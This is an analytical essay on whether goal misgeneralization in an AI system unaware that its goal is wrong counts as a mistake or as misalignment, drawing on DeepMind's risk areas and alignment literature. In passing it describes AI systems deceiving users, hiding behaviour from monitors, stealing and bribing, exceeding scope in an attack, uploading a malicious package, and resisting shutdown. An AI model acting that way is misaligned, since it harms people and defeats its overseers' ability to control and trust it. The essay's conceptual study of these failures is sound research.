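# Goal misgeneralization without awareness: mistake or misalignment?

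## Goal misgeneralization and the four risk areas

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine-learning system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, even though its training feedback was correct. AI alignment researchers have generally treated it as a form of misalignment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) has a short definition that counts harm as misalignment when the AI system "knowingly" causes it against the developer's intent. The paper classes harm that a system causes unknowingly as a mistake. Some systems with a wrong goal plausibly don't know that their developers wanted anything else. Whether their failures are misalignment or mistakes is partly a question about words, but DeepMind plans different safety measures for the two categories, so the answer could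 change what a developer does.

### The anti-expert experiment

One of the best-documented cases comes from an agent built for another purpose. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent that could learn a skill by watching another player. They built a simulated 3D world with bumpy ground, obstacles and a handful of coloured spheres. The agent had to visit the spheres in a cyclic order, which was chosen at random for each task. It received a reward of +1 for entering the correct next sphere and −1 for entering a wrong one. The first sphere it entered in an episode always gave +1.

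The agent was not told the correct order. With five spheres, and with either direction round the cycle acceptable, a random guess had a one in twelve chance of being right, so working out the order alone would usually involve wrong guesses. A scripted "expert" bot walked the correct route in the same world, and the agent could learn the order by watching it. The bot disappeared for parts of each training episode, so that the agent had to remember the route as well as follow it.

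The team trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The reward depended only on the agent's own visits to spheres, not on staying near the bot. The only other training signal, an "attention loss", pushed the network to predict the bot's position relative to the agent. Without it, the agent treated the bot as background noise and never learned the task. At every step, the network also received the previous step's reward as an input.

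In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the trained agent with an expert, a randomly moving bot, and an "anti-expert", a bot that always heads for an incorrect next sphere. They used 100 random seeds for each pairing. With the anti-expert, the agent navigated the obstacles competently but followed its partner to the wrong spheres and was penalized repeatedly. It scored far worse than a random policy, whereas doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1.

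The designers would have wanted the agent to follow the bot to the first sphere and then to the second, and to start trying other orders after receiving −1 there. The information it needed was in its input the whole time, and Shah and colleagues remark that it would be "straightforward in principle" for the agent to realize it was visiting the wrong places.

Bhoopchand and colleagues had already seen something similar in their own tests. When a bot led correctly for 900 steps and then went wrong, the agent kept following. When a bot demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared, the agent continued on the wrong route. This did not surprise them, since the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. The second test rules out the simplest description of the agent, that it just chases a moving body. "Doing what the partner showed" fits better, though the team did not establish whether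 the agent memorizes a path through space or an order of spheres.

### Two settings with the same score

During training, the bot's route matched the rewarding order, so an agent that aimed at the reward would have behaved and scored much the same as one that copied the bot. The formal model in *Goal Misgeneralization* generalizes this observation.

A learning algorithm selects one function from a large family. Each function maps inputs to outputs (for the sphere agent, a history of observations to an action), and the network's parameters, a list of numbers θ, determine which function it is. The algorithm selects θ using a score computed on the training data. Misgeneralization can occur when two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Since the score does not separate them, which one the algorithm selects depends on the model's inductive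 biases (its built-in tendencies towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values. The risk grows under distribution shift, when a system meets situations that differ from those it was trained on, as when an anti-expert replaces the expert.

Shah and colleagues give a toy case that is small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from two of her past choices. It models her as adding up three features of a flight, with a weight *c* on cost, *p* on the number of stops and *n* on flying at night, and as choosing the flight with the highest total. Both times Alice took a non-stop night flight and passed over two flights with one stop. After simplification, her choices put three constraints on the weights:

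- 3*c* ≥ *p*
- *n* ≥ *c* + *p*
- *c* + *n* ≥ *p*

Alice's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), meaning she dislikes paying, strongly dislikes stops, and dislikes night flights. These weights satisfy all three constraints, but so do (1, −5, 2), which describe someone who hates stops and *likes* expensive flights and night flights. An assistant that learns the second set predicts every training choice correctly, then books the worst flight for her from a new list. The training data contains no errors, but it has too little information about price and time of day to determine the signs of those two weights.

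The model shows that both settings are possible but does not predict which one training will produce. Most of the examples in the 2022 paper were built on purpose, so they provide little evidence of how often the problem arises in practice. The sphere agent is one of two examples that the paper describes as found "in the wild".

A bad θ₂ counts as goal misgeneralization only if two further conditions hold in the test situation. The system must be capable of achieving the intended goal, and its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal but consistent with some other one.

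Shah and colleagues call a model "capable" of a task in a given setting if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching the task from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little extra training. They stress that this definition is provisional. Behaviour is "consistent with a goal" if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, with no further tuning. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals, and the model's behaviour in training is consistent with both the intended and the unintended goal.

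Neither condition concerns what goes on inside the system. The 2022 paper states explicitly that a model need not have an internal representation of a goal, or a "desire" to pursue it. It draws on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had aims. Hubinger and colleagues' earlier notion of mesa-optimization, by contrast, covers learned systems that run an internal search with an explicitly represented objective. Under the 2022 definition, a system can have a wrong goal without representing any goal, including its developers'.

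The sphere agent meets at least part of the first condition, because it can navigate and, with a good guide, visits the spheres in the right order. With an anti-expert beside it, however, it has to discover the order by trial and error to achieve the intended goal, and Bhoopchand and colleagues found that their agent could not solve the task when the bot was absent from the start. The agent could still count as capable if a little tuning would bring out the skill. That seems plausible, because an agent the same team trained in a small, flat world with four spheres eventually learned to test orders for itself. But the anti-expert experiment only paired the agent with different bots and involved no tuning, so the agent's capability for the whole intended task remains a reasonable assumption.

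### Two neighbouring failures

The capability condition separates goal misgeneralization from ordinary breakdown. When Shah and colleagues flipped the same agent's observations vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is capability misgeneralization, in which a system behaves incompetently in a new situation and pursues no goal well. A stuck agent scores about zero, but the agent with the anti-expert did much worse because its skills still worked. Shah and colleagues' main reason for studying goal misgeneralization separately is that competent behaviour has larger effects, which can be correspondingly bad when the goal is wrong.

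Goal misgeneralization differs from specification gaming, in which a system satisfies a flawed reward or instruction in a way its designers did not want. Suppose the designers had rewarded the agent for staying close to the bot, expecting this to produce the right visits to the spheres. An agent that followed an anti-expert would then have been doing what the reward encouraged, and the remedy would start with the reward. In the actual experiment, the reward for spheres was correct, and it penalized the agent's behaviour at test. The attention loss makes the distinction slightly less clear, since the designers deliberately used it to bias the network towards its partner. But that loss was for predicting the partner's position, which an agent can do without going there.

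Shah and colleagues borrow a distinction between three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is the score they write down, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, often called outer misalignment. Goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives, or inner misalignment. In this older terminology, the sphere agent is misaligned regardless of what it knew.

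### DeepMind's four risk areas

The April 2025 paper sets out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Severe harm means incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, and AGI is roughly AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Shah and colleagues sort the risks into four areas. The definitions below are the short ones from the front of the paper.

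| Area | Short definition | Main driver of the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | The system helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | The system gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny and that it knows to be wrong |
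| Mistakes | A short sequence of outputs directly causes harm, and the system did not know it would have harmful consequences that the developer did not intend | The real world is complex | An agent running a power grid is unaware that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage |
| Structural risks | Harm arises from dynamics among many people, organizations or AI systems, and no change to one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would have prevented it | Incentives, culture and the like | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities |

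Shah and colleagues put two pathways to harm in the same area when similar measures would address both, which is why it matters to them whether there is an adversary and who it is. They also say that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and that many real scenarios will be mixtures. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. So a case can in principle fall under both misalignment and mistakes, or under neither.

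They also acknowledge that their misalignment category is narrow. It covers only cases in which the AI knowingly goes against the developer's intent, which they say is a subset of what the literature has considered part of alignment. DeepMind's public announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), described misalignment more broadly, as a system pursuing a goal different from human intentions, without requiring that the system know it is doing so.

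The 2025 paper lists goal misgeneralization as one of two sources of misalignment, and it notes in a footnote that "knowingly" refers to knowledge in a very expansive sense. Taken at face value, the paper's short definitions imply that an unaware system with a wrong goal makes a mistake, but the paper does not give such a system as an example of one.

Even at face value, the definition of a mistake is ambiguous. A system may not know that a harmful consequence will follow, as in DeepMind's power line example, or it may foresee the consequence but not know that the developer did not intend it. A system that competently pursues a wrong goal will often be in the second position, because competence at bringing something about tends to come with some ability to anticipate it.

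### What a system might represent

Talk of what a system "knows" therefore runs together at least three things that it might or might not represent:

1. the feature it is pursuing;
2. what its developers wanted;
3. the conflict between the two.

For the sphere agent, the feature is the route its partner demonstrates, and there is good evidence that the agent represents it. Bhoopchand and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which an expert demonstrated one of the two acceptable directions round the cycle, and the agent went in the demonstrated direction in every cycle it completed. It could also continue after the expert had left, so its memory must have held something about the route. The team also found individual units in the network that encode whether the expert is present.

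There is much less reason to think that the agent represents what its developers wanted. Another unit in the network responds when the agent is inside a sphere, whatever reward it receives, so that unit does not distinguish right spheres from wrong ones. This is evidence from only one unit, and the network probably holds some trace of the penalties, since it receives the previous reward and part of it estimates future reward. But training gave the agent little reason to treat a penalty as a sign that the demonstration was bad, because its experts were close to perfect and the team deliberately kept the tasks hard enough that relying on an expert remained worthwhile. A trace of "−1 at the last step" is also very different from a representation of what somebody intended. The agent's inputs are distance readings of its surroundings and its own last reward, and it is hard to see how it could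 have formed any notion of developers from those.

The agent cannot represent a conflict between what its developers wanted and what it is pursuing unless it has some representation of what they wanted. The penalty was visible to the agent, so it had the information needed to detect a problem, but this doesn't show that it detected one.

A hypothetical from Shah and colleagues in the 2022 paper shows the opposite case. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life, but it acquires the goal of booking restaurants instead of arranging meetings wherever she prefers. During the pandemic it knows that she would rather have a video call, but it persuades her to go to the restaurant by telling her something false about vaccines. That assistant represents all three things. An intermediate assistant could correctly say what Alice prefers if asked, but never use that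 answer when booking. It would represent the feature and her wishes without comparing them.

All of these systems meet, or could meet, the 2022 definition of goal misgeneralization, which is about behaviour and ability. They are classified differently only if the definition of misalignment refers to what a system knows. The sphere agent harms no one, so strictly it falls under none of the four areas. But a more powerful system with the same structure could do damage. It would have a wrong goal, skills that still work, and no representation that anyone wanted something else. That damage could be called a mistake, because the system did not know it was acting against its developers, or misalignment, because it was competently pursuing the wrong goal.

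## The case for calling an unaware wrong goal a mistake

Under a strict knowledge criterion, harm counts as misalignment only if the system represents that the developer did not intend it. Otherwise the harm is a mistake. Few people, if any, seem to have argued for applying this criterion to goal misgeneralization, and some recent accounts of AI risk lean towards calling such cases misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a system as misaligned if it has a propensity for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users or society, and sets no condition on what the system knows. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) distinguishes harm caused by an AI's mistakes from harm caused by misalignment, much as DeepMind does, but it counts inner misalignment as misalignment. The strict position is therefore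 a reconstruction from DeepMind's wording and from remarks by people who may not hold it.

### What the wording implies

In the overview figure of the 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues are blunter than in the short definitions. They describe misalignment as a system taking actions "that it knows the developer didn't intend", and a mistake as a system causing harm "without realizing it".

The sphere agent harmed nobody, so testing these phrases requires a more dangerous version of the same design. One example would be a robot in a chemical plant that learns to open valves in the right order by watching a human operator. Every operator it meets in training knows the order. After deployment, it works with an operator who has an outdated diagram. It receives a penalty signal at each wrong valve, as the sphere agent did at each wrong sphere, but it keeps copying him and bursts a tank.

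The robot meets most of the conditions for misalignment. It caused harm against the intent of its developers, who penalized wrong valves. But it does not meet the "knowingly" condition. Like the sphere agent, the robot has no representation of what its developers wanted, so it can't know that it was acting against their intent. This isn't misuse either, since the operator did not mean to burst anything. It fits the definition of a mistake because the robot did not foresee the burst tank.

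The robot is harder to classify if it predicted that the tank would burst but didn't know that anyone would mind. Neither of the figure's phrases would then describe it. The longer definition of a mistake can cover this robot only if an error remains a mistake until the system knows both the consequence and the developer's attitude to it. The strict reading depends on that interpretation.

The strict reading also has support beyond the word "knowingly". Shah and colleagues define the four areas by structural features such as "which actor, if any, has bad intent", and misalignment is the area in which the AI is the adversary. The valve robot is not an adversary, and it would have copied a competent operator just as readily. However, the strict reading has to set aside the paper's broad sense of "know".

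### An author's gloss

Samuel Albanie, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the paper, has lent the strict reading some support. In the podcast interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), Filan proposed that misalignment is roughly when "the model does a bad thing knowing that it's bad" and nobody else got it to do so. Albanie called this a good high-level summary, with "slight nuances". Filan then pointed out that, under some of the paper's wording, a misused model could also count as misaligned. Albanie agreed that the areas overlap and leave things out, and said they are mainly useful for organizing mitigations. Misuse calls for measures such as security and filtering harmful requests, whereas misalignment calls for work on the AI's internal goals and learning process.

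Albanie's reaction is weak evidence about the definition, because he was responding to Filan's phrase and had mostly worked on the paper's background assumptions, not its risk areas. The phrase also blurs a distinction the strict criterion depends on, between knowing that an act is bad and knowing that the developer did not intend it. One of Shah and colleagues' examples of misalignment is an AI city planner that fabricates polls to get its layout adopted. The planner knows that most people would dislike the layout but believes it is acting in their interest, so it might not count as misaligned under Filan's wording.

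About twenty minutes later, Albanie said something that counts against the strict reading. He linked goal misgeneralization to the term "inner misalignment" and said that "robust training" targets it, without distinguishing systems that know their goal is unwanted from systems that don't. Robust training is meant to make good behaviour carry over to new situations, and it is one of three parts of DeepMind's programme for producing an aligned model. If the areas exist to organize mitigations, the mitigation he named puts goal misgeneralization under misalignment. A defender of the strict reading could answer that one technique may serve two areas, and Shah and colleagues also recommend robustness techniques against mistakes. So the interview supports a knowledge condition in general but doesn't show that Albanie would apply it to an unaware wrong goal.

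### Defences that a developer could leave out

Albanie's point about mitigations suggests a practical argument for the strict criterion. DeepMind's second line of defence against misalignment is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Such defences add complications. For example, Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid using the monitor as a training signal, because the model could learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

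In the 2022 paper, Shah and colleagues note that unless a model "knows" its actions are not what people intended, it has no reason to deceive them. They contrast two very capable systems that behave identically in training. One does the task as intended, while the other has a different goal and behaves well because it knows that people may shut it down. An unaware system with a wrong goal would also look fine in training, but only because the situations that would expose it had not come up. If a tester puts an outdated diagram in front of the valve robot's operator, the robot will copy the wrong order whether or not anyone is watching. Ordinary tests therefore reveal more about this robot than about the deceptive system. A developer who could be sure that a system was unaware might reasonably rely less on surveillance and more on varied tests.

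Defenders of the strict reading would probably also claim that an unaware system does not conceal its behaviour, evade tests or resist correction. Deliberate concealment and evasion do seem to require some representation of an observer who would object, but resistance requires less. A system with a long-term goal could prevent an engineer from switching it off simply because it would make no further progress once off. It might treat the engineer as an obstacle, like a locked door, without representing what the engineer wants. Ignorance of the developer's intent is therefore a good reason to expect that a system won't conceal its behaviour or evade tests, but a weaker reason to expect that it won't resist correction.

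Developers can also do without adversarial defences only while the system remains unaware that its goal is wrong. Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper describes a hypothetical coding system that is supposed to write useful software but acquires the goal of getting people to click "merge", the button that accepts its changes. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write good code. The system then reads enough of the internet to understand that it is a neural network, and that researchers monitor it and would shut it down for catastrophic behaviour. It secretly steals billions of dollars and uses the money to bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but it isolates the difficulty well because the goal stays the same and only the system's knowledge changes. Under the strict criterion, the wrong goal would be a source of mistakes at the start and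 misalignment by the end, and a developer who had left out the defences would have to notice when the change happened.

### A narrower word, and no blame for ignorance

Calling an unaware wrong goal a mistake would also make the vocabulary clearer. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that "misalignment" risks becoming a catch-all explanation for failure if people treat harmful or retrospectively "unintended" outcomes as evidence of it. He also cites a case that is misalignment on any reading of "knowingly". In 2026, OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that agents recognized the attack was unintended. One noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", then argued for continuing because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it.

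Those agents had registered the limit and went past it, whereas the valve robot had never registered that there was one. An investigator would want to know this at once, and using one word for both cases hides it. To solve the catch-all problem, however, Großmann instead wants developers to fix the intended target in advance and judge the system against it, rather than reconstruct their intentions after something goes wrong. The plant's developers had fixed the valve order in advance and the robot departed from it, so the robot could still count as misaligned on his approach. His argument supports a stricter use of the word, but not a knowledge condition.

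The strict criterion also avoids treating ignorance as blameworthy. Words like "adversary" and "bad intent" suggest that the robot meant to burst the tank, and they could lead investigators to look for motives when the trouble lay in training data that contained no bad demonstrations. Großmann draws a comparison with negligence law, which he notes judges an action by what was knowable at the time, and not just by whether it turned out badly. This protects the ignorant from being judged in hindsight, but what was knowable includes more than what anyone actually knew. A human assistant who kept opening valves despite a series of penalty signals would seem careless, even if he never realized that anything was wrong.

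Cybersecurity tests of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced a case between knowledge and innocent ignorance. Anthropic had stated in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, and Claude gained unauthorized access to the real infrastructure of three organizations. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic still calls this misalignment because the environment offered clear evidence that the internet was real. Its assessment of the incidents also lists "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

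This case is not clearly goal misgeneralization, but it is a problem for any two-way split between knowing and not knowing. If the stated belief was sincere, the upload appears to count as a mistake under the strict criterion, even though the model disregarded evidence it had. One can accept that result, since Anthropic's own prompt supplied the false belief. But the strict criterion then doesn't distinguish recklessness from honest error, though many people would judge recklessness more harshly.

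### Missing capability or missing information

In the 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues write that mistakes happen "due to a lack of capabilities or information". Their example of a lack of capability is an AI system that suggested adding glue to get cheese to stick to pizza because it failed to recognize sarcasm. Their example of a lack of information is a medical system that may decide badly because it sees only digital records, while doctors pass on key facts by word of mouth.

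Goal misgeneralization fits this description poorly. By definition, the system remains capable of achieving the intended goal, and in the anti-expert experiment the agent's inputs included the penalties. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) comes closest to supporting the strict reading, but its category of mistakes doesn't fit goal misgeneralization either. The paper concerns AI agents that operate a computer, and it separates "True Unintended Behaviors" from "General Mistakes" to set aside failures that better capabilities would fix. Its procedure uses an agent's written reasoning to determine whether the harmful behaviour was an intended goal or an error made while pursuing a benign one. Like the strict criterion, it looks for deliberate planning before classing harm as more than a mistake. But it reserves "General Mistakes" for capability limitations as opposed to failures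 of "goal alignment", and an unaware wrong goal is a failure of goal alignment with the capabilities intact.

The best reply is that the sphere agent did lack information in one sense, so its error belongs with that of the medical system. A reward is a number, not a representation of what developers want, and training had not taught the agent to read a penalty as a sign of a bad guide. Similarly, a visitor to the chemical plant can see a needle move on an unlabelled dial without knowing that the tank is about to burst.

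The reply works reasonably well for the sphere agent but less well where developers state their wishes in words. In another of the 2022 experiments, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each sample had exactly two unknown variables, whose values the model was supposed to ask for. The prompt also included the instruction to "provide the value of the expression when the values of all variables are known". When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, the model first asked "What's 6?" and only then answered 8. It had apparently picked up the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The model could do the arithmetic and had the instruction in English, so it lacked neither capability nor information in any ordinary sense. It may still have failed to connect the instruction with what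 it was doing, in which case it was unaware of the conflict.

On the strict reading, that failure to connect could also count as a lack of information. But then every unaware wrong goal would involve a lack of information by definition, and Shah and colleagues' remark would no longer help explain why such goals are mistakes. This reading also obscures the difference between the medical system, which lacked a fact that somebody could have given it, and Gopher, which had the relevant sentence but did not act on it. Whether the usual remedies for mistakes would change behaviour like Gopher's is a separate question.

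### Harm that builds up over many steps

DeepMind's definition also limits mistakes to a "short sequence of outputs" that directly causes harm. Shah and colleagues explain that the sequence must be short enough that the broader social and technical context stays roughly constant while the system produces it. This separates mistakes from structural risks, whose causes extend over long periods, which in principle leaves plenty of time to counteract them.

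Some unaware systems cause damage gradually. In the 2022 paper, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees in a simple grid world, where trees grew back faster when more were left standing. The agent learned continuously and could never reset the world. At first it chopped too poorly to threaten the forest, and any improvement brought more reward, so its experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became competent, it kept chopping when only one to three trees remained, and in most copies of the world it destroyed the forest. It then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to hold back. When the team set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent chopped down every tree and the forest could not recover.

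If a much more powerful system managed a real fishery in this way and the fishery collapsed, the failure would not fit any of the four areas on the strict reading. It would not be misalignment, because the system would not know that its developers wanted something else. It would not be misuse, because no user would have asked for the collapse. It would not be a structural risk, because changing one system's goal would have prevented the harm. And it probably would not count as a mistake, because the collapse would come from thousands of decisions.

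Shah and colleagues never claimed that the four areas were exhaustive. This keeps DeepMind's list from contradicting itself but does little to help the strict criterion classify unaware wrong goals, which was its purpose. Reading "short" in light of its purpose helps more. If the law, the market and the people around the fishery barely change while the system is running, a few thousand decisions might still count as a short sequence. The unaware wrong goals of many long-running systems would then count as mistakes again, though probably not those of a system that runs for decades while institutions adapt to it.

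In the grid world, the agent destroys the forest because the same goal leads it to cut down tree after tree. Cutting down any one tree would be harmless if the agent then held back, so dividing the run into many small mistakes would leave out the cause of the disaster.

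## The case for calling a wrong goal misalignment whatever the system knows

The tree-chopping agent's goal can explain the loss of the forest whether or not the agent knew that anybody wanted the trees. The objective criterion relies on this kind of explanation. It counts harm as misalignment if the harm comes from the system having the wrong goal, whatever the system knows. Several texts that gave AI alignment its vocabulary use some version of this criterion, though an influential early paper groups failures differently.

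### Accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines "accidents" as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when designers specify the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process or make other implementation errors. This definition does not depend on what the system knows. But it groups wrong objectives with ordinary technical faults, so it could also be cited as a precedent for calling a wrong goal a mistake.

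Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design process went wrong. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box might knock over a vase in its path. Sometimes the designer can recognize good behaviour but can't practically check for it often. In other cases the objective is correct, but the training data is insufficient or badly chosen, or the model is not expressive enough. For instance, a robot that learned to clean offices might use the same methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

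The valve robot that copied an operator with an outdated diagram fits imperfectly in the same group as the factory cleaner. It seems to belong there because its penalties were correct and it had trained only with competent operators. But Amodei and colleagues describe this group as cases in which a system with perfect beliefs would have behaved correctly. If the valve robot's goal is to copy the operator, it could have perfect beliefs about the tank and still copy him. The 2016 classification has no separate category for a system that learns a different goal from a correct reward.

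*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) still uses "accidental" in much the same way, for any unintended harm, including harm from a system that fails to learn the intended behaviour. It also warns against assuming that the objective is to blame, since the fault may lie in the specification, the learning, the execution or an interaction between them. Anyone applying the objective criterion therefore has to find the source of the fault first.

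### What a system is trying to do

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors, called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do, and misaligned if it is not. His usual example of misalignment is a system that wants many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The definition does not require the system to know what humanity wants.

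Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that intent alignment is more demanding than it may look. To be intent aligned with a user, a system has to act on something like a hypothesis about what she wants. Sharing her taste for apples is not enough. If it buys apples because it wrongly believes that she prefers them to oranges, it has made an error but is still trying to do what she wants.

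The sphere agent very probably has no hypothesis about its designers, so it is not trying to do what they want. By Christiano's definition it was misaligned all along, even when it followed a perfect expert to every correct sphere. This is nearly the reverse of the strict knowledge criterion, under which not knowing what the developers want is a reason to call the harm a mistake. However, the label is not very useful for such a simple agent, just as it would not be useful to call a thermostat misaligned because it has no hypothesis about the householder.

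Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as "unintended behavior that arises specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives", which does not require such a hypothesis. Suppose a system tries to make money on the stock market, as its designer wished, but misjudges a share price. Its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, because the problem is its competence. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to a heat-seeking missile pursuing the wrong target, and to an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation. The missile is the better comparison for an unaware system, since a thief normally knows that the company would object.

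In another of Carlsmith's examples, the designers of a system that runs an electrical grid want it to supply two towns, but a problem with its objectives makes it send power to only one of them during certain storms. Carlsmith calls this misaligned without saying what the system knows about its designers' wishes. More information about the storm would not make the system supply the second town, whereas in DeepMind's own power-grid example, which DeepMind classes as a mistake, telling the agent that the line needed maintenance would probably have prevented the outage.

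The sphere agent is misaligned on this definition, provided that it has objectives. Its behaviour beside the anti-expert was competent and unintended, a combination that Carlsmith regards as characteristic of misalignment. He also distinguishes "practical" alignment, which covers only the inputs a system will actually receive, from "full" alignment, which covers every input that physics allows. A valve robot that only ever worked beside competent operators would be practically but not fully aligned, because its goal would have been wrong from the start even though no situation had revealed it.

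Carlsmith concedes that he has no rigorous way to tell whether unintended behaviour comes from a system's objectives or from something else, and he doubts that the distinction will always be deep. He also notes that designers may have no intentions at all about some situations, such as how a robot should react to an asteroid impact. Similarly, the sphere agent's designers trained it with near-perfect experts and may never have considered how it should act with bad ones. He suggests that in such cases it may be better to ask whether the behaviour would be unwanted.

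### Wrong goals that need no model of the right one

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed account of how a learned goal can go wrong. It examines mesa-optimization, in which a learned system is itself an optimizer with an objective represented inside it. This objective may differ from the training objective, the score the learning algorithm used to select the system. The paper calls a system "pseudo-aligned" if its objective agrees with the training objective on past training data but not robustly elsewhere. It describes several ways a system can be pseudo-aligned and two ways it can be robustly aligned.

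| Kind | What the system pursues | Must it model the training objective? | Robustly aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect alignment | Sweeping dusty floors as often as possible, so it scatters the dust again when it can | No | No |
| Instrumental alignment | Dust in its vacuum cleaner, so it vacuums the soil out of a potted plant | No, except in the deceptive form | No |
| Approximate alignment | A slightly inaccurate copy of the training objective | No | No |
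| Suboptimality alignment | Reducing the amount of stuff in existence, in the false belief that cleaning destroys dirt | No | No |
| Deceptive alignment | A long-term goal of its own, which it protects by performing well in training | Yes | No |
| Corrigible alignment | Whatever its model says the training objective is | Yes | Yes |
| Internal alignment | The training objective itself | No, the objective is built into its goal | Yes |

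Whether a system knows the training objective is a poor guide to whether it is aligned. Most kinds of misaligned system need no model of that objective. The vacuuming robot has to understand that cleaning the floor puts dust in its bag, but it need not understand that anyone is selecting it for clean floors. A deceptive system does need some model of the training objective, but so does a corrigible one, which is robustly aligned. Only the corrigible system's own goal points to that model.

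The sphere agent's place in this scheme depends on whether it searches for actions that reproduce its partner's route, which the anti-expert experiment does not settle. If it does, it is a case of side-effect alignment, because following the expert caused it to enter the right spheres during training. Otherwise, it has no internal objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense and falls outside their main categories.

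Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect that many systems with wrong goals will be unaware that their goals are wrong. A system that cares only about the training objective has to work out what would serve it in each situation. Training can save the system this work by giving it a proxy to pursue directly. They illustrate this with a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To have a reason to avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to realize that stubbing it might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. The argument is informal, and they say there is no complete theory of when pseudo-alignment occurs.

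Hubinger and colleagues' comparison with evolution also bears on the role of awareness. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people care about food, friends and sex, and some decide not to have children. That gap existed long before anybody had heard of genes. They warn that the analogy will not survive intense scrutiny, and evolution has no intentions for anyone to violate. Still, it is a familiar case in which learning about the selection process left the goals much as they were.

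### Recent definitions

Most recent definitions also don't require awareness. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls an AI system misaligned when its goals are not what its designers want them to be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines misalignment as a system's goals, and hence its behaviour, deviating from what humans intended. It contrasts this with "pure malfunction", such as older GPT models explaining the word "distribute" when asked about an extremely rare string of characters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes closest to naming goal misgeneralization, because one component of its alignment problem is that a system can learn to pursue something unintended even when its specification was correct.

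Some security researchers sort individual actions in a similar way. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) considers an agent that has permission to fix a storage overflow and deletes the whole production database. If the agent is still trying to free up space, the paper classes the deletion as "capability misuse", a failure of a single action. If the agent has adopted data destruction as its objective, the same command is "task drift". The classification depends on whether the governing objective has changed, not on whether the agent knows what its developers wanted. But the paper treats both as alignment violations, so its notion of misalignment is broader than Carlsmith's.

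Other definitions focus more on behaviour than on goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told one user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. The report calls the chatbot misaligned in the sense that it produced outputs no one intended. According to Großmann, definitions that OpenAI and METR published in 2026 cover unauthorized, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour, whether or not it causes harm. Deceiving someone presumably requires some awareness, but as he describes these definitions, unintended behaviour is enough.

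Shah and colleagues' 2025 paper is unusual among these definitions in including the word "knowingly". The others all omit awareness, but their agreement is weaker evidence for the objective criterion than it seems. Their writers may have judged awareness irrelevant, or they may never have considered an unaware system.

### Errors that point the same way

The main argument for the objective criterion is that noticing its errors gives a system with the wrong goal no reason to stop making them. A system with the right goal fails by its own standard when it gets something wrong, so it has a reason to correct the error once it notices. For a system with the wrong goal, the same outcome may be a success. Its errors all tend toward that goal, and greater skill can make it better at producing them. Hubinger and colleagues' robot that wants less stuff to exist is an extreme case. It cleans well only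 while it believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so correcting the belief would make its behaviour worse.

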